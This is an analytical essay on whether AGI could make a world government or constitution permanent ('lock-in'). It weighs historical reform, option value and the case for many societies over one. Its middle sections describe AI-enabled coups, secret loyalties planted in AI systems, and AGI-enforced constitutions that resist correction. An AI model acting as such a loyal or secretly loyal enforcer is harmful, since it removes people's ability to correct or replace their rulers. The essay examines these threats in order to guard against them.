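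The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the example of other countries is especially dangerous to totalitarian states. In extracts from a book chapter, published by Econlib (2005), he argues that such a state lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in the system. But a state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it falls dangerously behind. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites his claim that Soviet party members lost faith because people elsewhere were obviously "richer and happier". A world government would leave no other country for comparison, and Caplan calls movement towards one the great political danger.

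His claim is plausible for the Soviet elite. Mikhail Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and later wrote that he had wondered why people there lived better. But a richer neighbour does not always weaken a regime. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden who could not. The viewers were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government, perhaps because Western entertainment made life there more bearable.

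### How past regimes changed

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons governments have not lasted, and ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove those reasons. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

| Source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government |
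| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI officials that never die |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A point at which nothing important is left to invent, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | AI soldiers and police that always obey |

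AI alone would not remedy foreign intervention, because the remedy is political. But it might help, because rival powers could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise that they would not otherwise trust each other to keep.

Ending ageing might matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways. Caplan, by contrast, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China.

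The most serious change for reform from within is the possible end of rebellion. Some rebels win because the regime's own soldiers let them, and loyal machines would prevent that. Others are strong enough to win anyway, but a regime with a vast economic and military lead could prevent anyone from becoming that strong. It could also watch everyone. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall far enough for a regime to assign an AI to each person. They doubt it would need to go that far, because it would mainly have to control powerful weapons and stop people from leaving to found a rival society in space.

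AI could also make strikes useless. South African unions were powerful because the mines needed their members, and the slaves who left Banamba deprived their masters of labour. If machines grow the food and run the power stations, rulers lose nothing when people refuse to work.

Finnveden and colleagues add that such a regime would have little need to censor ideas, since its critics could not threaten it. British abolitionists' petitions mattered, however, because members of parliament could lose their seats or reputations. A regime that depends on nobody could let abolitionists publish whatever they liked and still ignore them.

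### A constitution that enforces itself

MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, describes how a dominant power could use AGI to make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI control of the government, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
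3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original version to check that the AGIs now in charge have not drifted from their goals.

He compares this to being able to ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution. Constitutions have adapted partly because judges reinterpret old texts as opinion changes, and an AGI of this kind would prevent that. Finnveden and colleagues note that a regime really afraid of drift could go further and halt progress in philosophy.

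The people living under the constitution might not want to change it either. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to approve of him. Choosing preferences in this way could slow moral progress even in a free society, because much of that progress may come from young people who do not share their elders' views.

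A ruler would not need all these tools at once. If a world government can secure itself for ten years, it can use that time to find ways to last another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It implies that people could lose the chance to correct their rulers well before anyone has built a permanent regime.

A small group might take power by similar means. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that coup leaders have always needed other people's cooperation. A head of state could instead fill the army with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later adopts, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

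Many rival powers could coexist without being able to correct one another. MacAskill considers a future in which defence is much easier than attack, perhaps because groups hold separate star systems. No group could then force another to give up a cruel practice, although the other group might still learn from a better example.

### Feasible or likely?

Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue about what AGI would make possible. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could stop changing altogether. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals, because they cannot rule out sources of drift they haven't thought of. They also accept that hardly anyone may want to build an institution whose goals even its founders could never change.

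They do offer one general reason to expect lock-in. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. A chance of 0.1% a year comes to about 63% over a thousand years. But the chance might not be fixed, since people who saw the danger could act to reduce it.

MacAskill goes further and thinks events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to shape the very long-term future. He expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest after a rapid take-off in AI research. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of such a take-off starting within ten years at over one in three. *Beyond Existential Risk* judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction.

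Caplan's estimate is much lower. Econlib (2008) quotes him as giving a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. The estimates conflict less than they appear to, because lock-in includes good and minor outcomes, whereas Caplan's estimate covers only one terrible outcome. All of them are personal judgements, since nobody has a record of earlier civilisations from which to calculate a rate.

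### Option value in a bad future

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz apply the option value argument to settling space. The option makes survival more valuable only if our descendants would decide better than we would whether to go ahead. They would need good values, a sound understanding of the consequences, enough selflessness to give up the profits, and enough coordination to keep any single group from going ahead regardless. If they lacked any one of these, they would lose the option.

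But people who met all these conditions would probably settle space fairly decently anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures under indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not call a halt.

Suppose humanity's future is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and people in the bad future have some chance of stopping it and bringing its value to zero. If they have no chance, survival is worth nothing on average. It is worth only 0.5 if they have a 10% chance, and 4.5 if they have a 90% chance. The wisdom of people in the good future makes no difference, because they have nothing to stop.

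Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own, more complicated model gave an option value of 0.07, assuming the value of the future most likely lies between −0.9 and +0.9. They still favour reducing extinction risk, but mostly for other reasons, such as the international cooperation this work encourages.

A later essay, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, asks why a world would have become so terrible if its people could reflect carefully and agree to stop. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who researches how to prevent future suffering, as saying that leaving moral questions to wise descendants helps "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". It also cites Anthony DiGiovanni's point that people who settle distant stars before agreeing on their values may end up too far apart to coordinate. The essay recommends more effort to improve the future if humanity survives, and does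 not recommend extinction.

In 1780 Britain ran the world's largest slave trade, but people already living there would later persuade it to stop. A society can do terrible things for generations and still keep the means to correct itself, so not every bad future is hopeless. But British reformers needed time and a parliament they could influence, and lock-in could deprive future reformers of both.

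Gloor himself accepts that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important. One reader of the essay observed that its criticism applies only to the claim that survival keeps our options open. If anything, the criticism supports keeping options open in other ways, such as delaying a permanent world constitution.

### Twenty societies or one

With many societies, it is more likely that at least one will reform itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each of twenty independent societies with a cruel practice has a 5% chance per century of reforming itself. The chance that all twenty fail in a given century is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

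| Case | Chance of at least one reform |
|---|---|
| One society, one century | 5% |
| Twenty independent societies, one century | 64% |
| One society, twenty centuries at 5% | 64% |
| One society whose chance halves every century | Never more than 10% |

A single society can therefore make up for having no neighbours by lasting long enough, provided its chance of reform stays at 5%. Lock-in means the chance falls towards zero. If it halves every century, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the society will probably never reform, however long it lasts.

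The comparison assumes that the twenty societies are independent. If they share so much trade and culture that they behave like five blocs, the chance of at least one reform in a century drops to 23%. The comparison also assumes that the single society has the same 5% chance of reform as each of the twenty. A world society might do better because it contains more potential reformers, or worse because its rulers are harder to challenge.

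Twenty societies do better on average than one only if reform also spreads from the society that changes to the rest. Otherwise, on average, only one of the twenty will have reformed after a century. If all are the same size, 95% of people will still live with the practice, the same as the average for a single society.

Finally, reversals and other bad ideas must not spread as reforms do. If each of the twenty societies also has a 5% chance per century of inventing a new cruelty, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so in a given century. Competition can then favor the cruel practice, as it did after 1846, when British demand for cheap sugar fed the slave trade to Brazil and Cuba.

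### Variety or coercion?

In the example, no society is coerced until one that has already reformed starts to press the others. This fits the history fairly well, since outside powers that campaigned against a practice had usually turned against it at home first, as Britain did with the slave trade. The first to change has to do so without being forced. A world of many societies gives people more places to try living without a practice and lets others see the results.

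But a neighbor's good example is often not enough. Northern American states began to abolish slavery in 1780, and Southern planters lived beside free states for eighty years without giving it up. Variety can start a reform, but when the people who profit from a practice also control the law, it may take force to complete it.

Outsiders have also made things worse. The Indian penal code of 1860, which made it a crime to hold slaves, also made gay sex punishable by up to life in prison. India's Supreme Court did not strike down the ban on consensual acts between adults until 2018. Isolated Japan had almost completely given up guns, but its government started to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A single order would at least have no foreigners who could undo a good reform.

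Foreign threats can also strengthen bad governments. The attack on Iran in 2026 divided the opposition and was followed by harsher repression. A commenter on the extracts published by Econlib argued that a would-be world dictator would have no external enemy, the usual excuse for emergency powers. This is reasonable, but dictators can find enemies at home. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin's Great Terror of 1936–38, which killed around a million people and purged the Communist Party and civil society of opposition.

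### Substitutes for outsiders

A single order could try to get the benefits of having neighbours from differences among its own regions. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies and regions. If twenty regions could each end a practice without permission from the centre, the chance that at least one would do so could be as high as in a world of twenty states.

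Regions that are free to reform are also free to abuse people. The central government can step in when they do, as Washington did in the American South, but no higher authority can step in when the central government is abusive. The regions would need some power to resist it, such as control of their own police or a veto over constitutional changes, though the more power they have, the less the arrangement resembles a single order.

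Free movement would let people leave a bad region. The Cato Institute objects that nobody harmed by a world government could "vote with their feet" against it. This is true of its worldwide laws. A central law can also stop people from escaping to another region. In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return runaways, so thousands of Black people went on to Canada, where American law could not reach them. Under a single world order, there would be no outside country to flee to.

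Elections let people replace their rulers without a revolt, and they also settle succession. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government could be impossible to overthrow and still let voters change its policies. AGI could even protect voters by ensuring that elections take place and that losers leave office. Such an order would be locked in only in the sense that nobody could abolish its elections.

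Whether such an order could correct itself would then depend on who could vote. Slaves had no vote, and neither did the widows whom sati killed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise the possibility that future societies will use huge numbers of digital minds as tools, and that some of these minds will be able to suffer. If the founders did not give these minds the vote, a perfectly enforced democracy could exploit them forever.

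Independent courts can protect people who lose elections if someone enforces their rulings. Courts can also take protection away, as the US Supreme Court did in *Cruikshank*. Under a single order, a victim who lost in the highest court would have no foreign government or international body to appeal to.

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends measures that could begin before any such order exists. Major international laws could expire unless governments renew them, so reformers would not need a majority to repeal a bad one. Governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space and make sure that no single country or company controls AGI. Davidson and his co-authors would add checks for secret loyalties in AI systems and rules against helping anyone seize power.

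However, expiry dates would weaken good laws along with bad ones. Legal slavery never returned to the American South, partly because the Thirteenth Amendment was so hard to repeal. Founders might therefore make a few basic protections permanent and let most other laws lapse, but they would have to choose the right ones to make permanent.

Refusing to create a single order also has risks. Bostrom thinks such an order could prevent arms races that might otherwise lead to extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but permanently makes the future 5% worse by reducing diversity and freedom. If surviving without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. If the risk of extinction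 were 10%, refusing would be worth 90, so accepting would be better.
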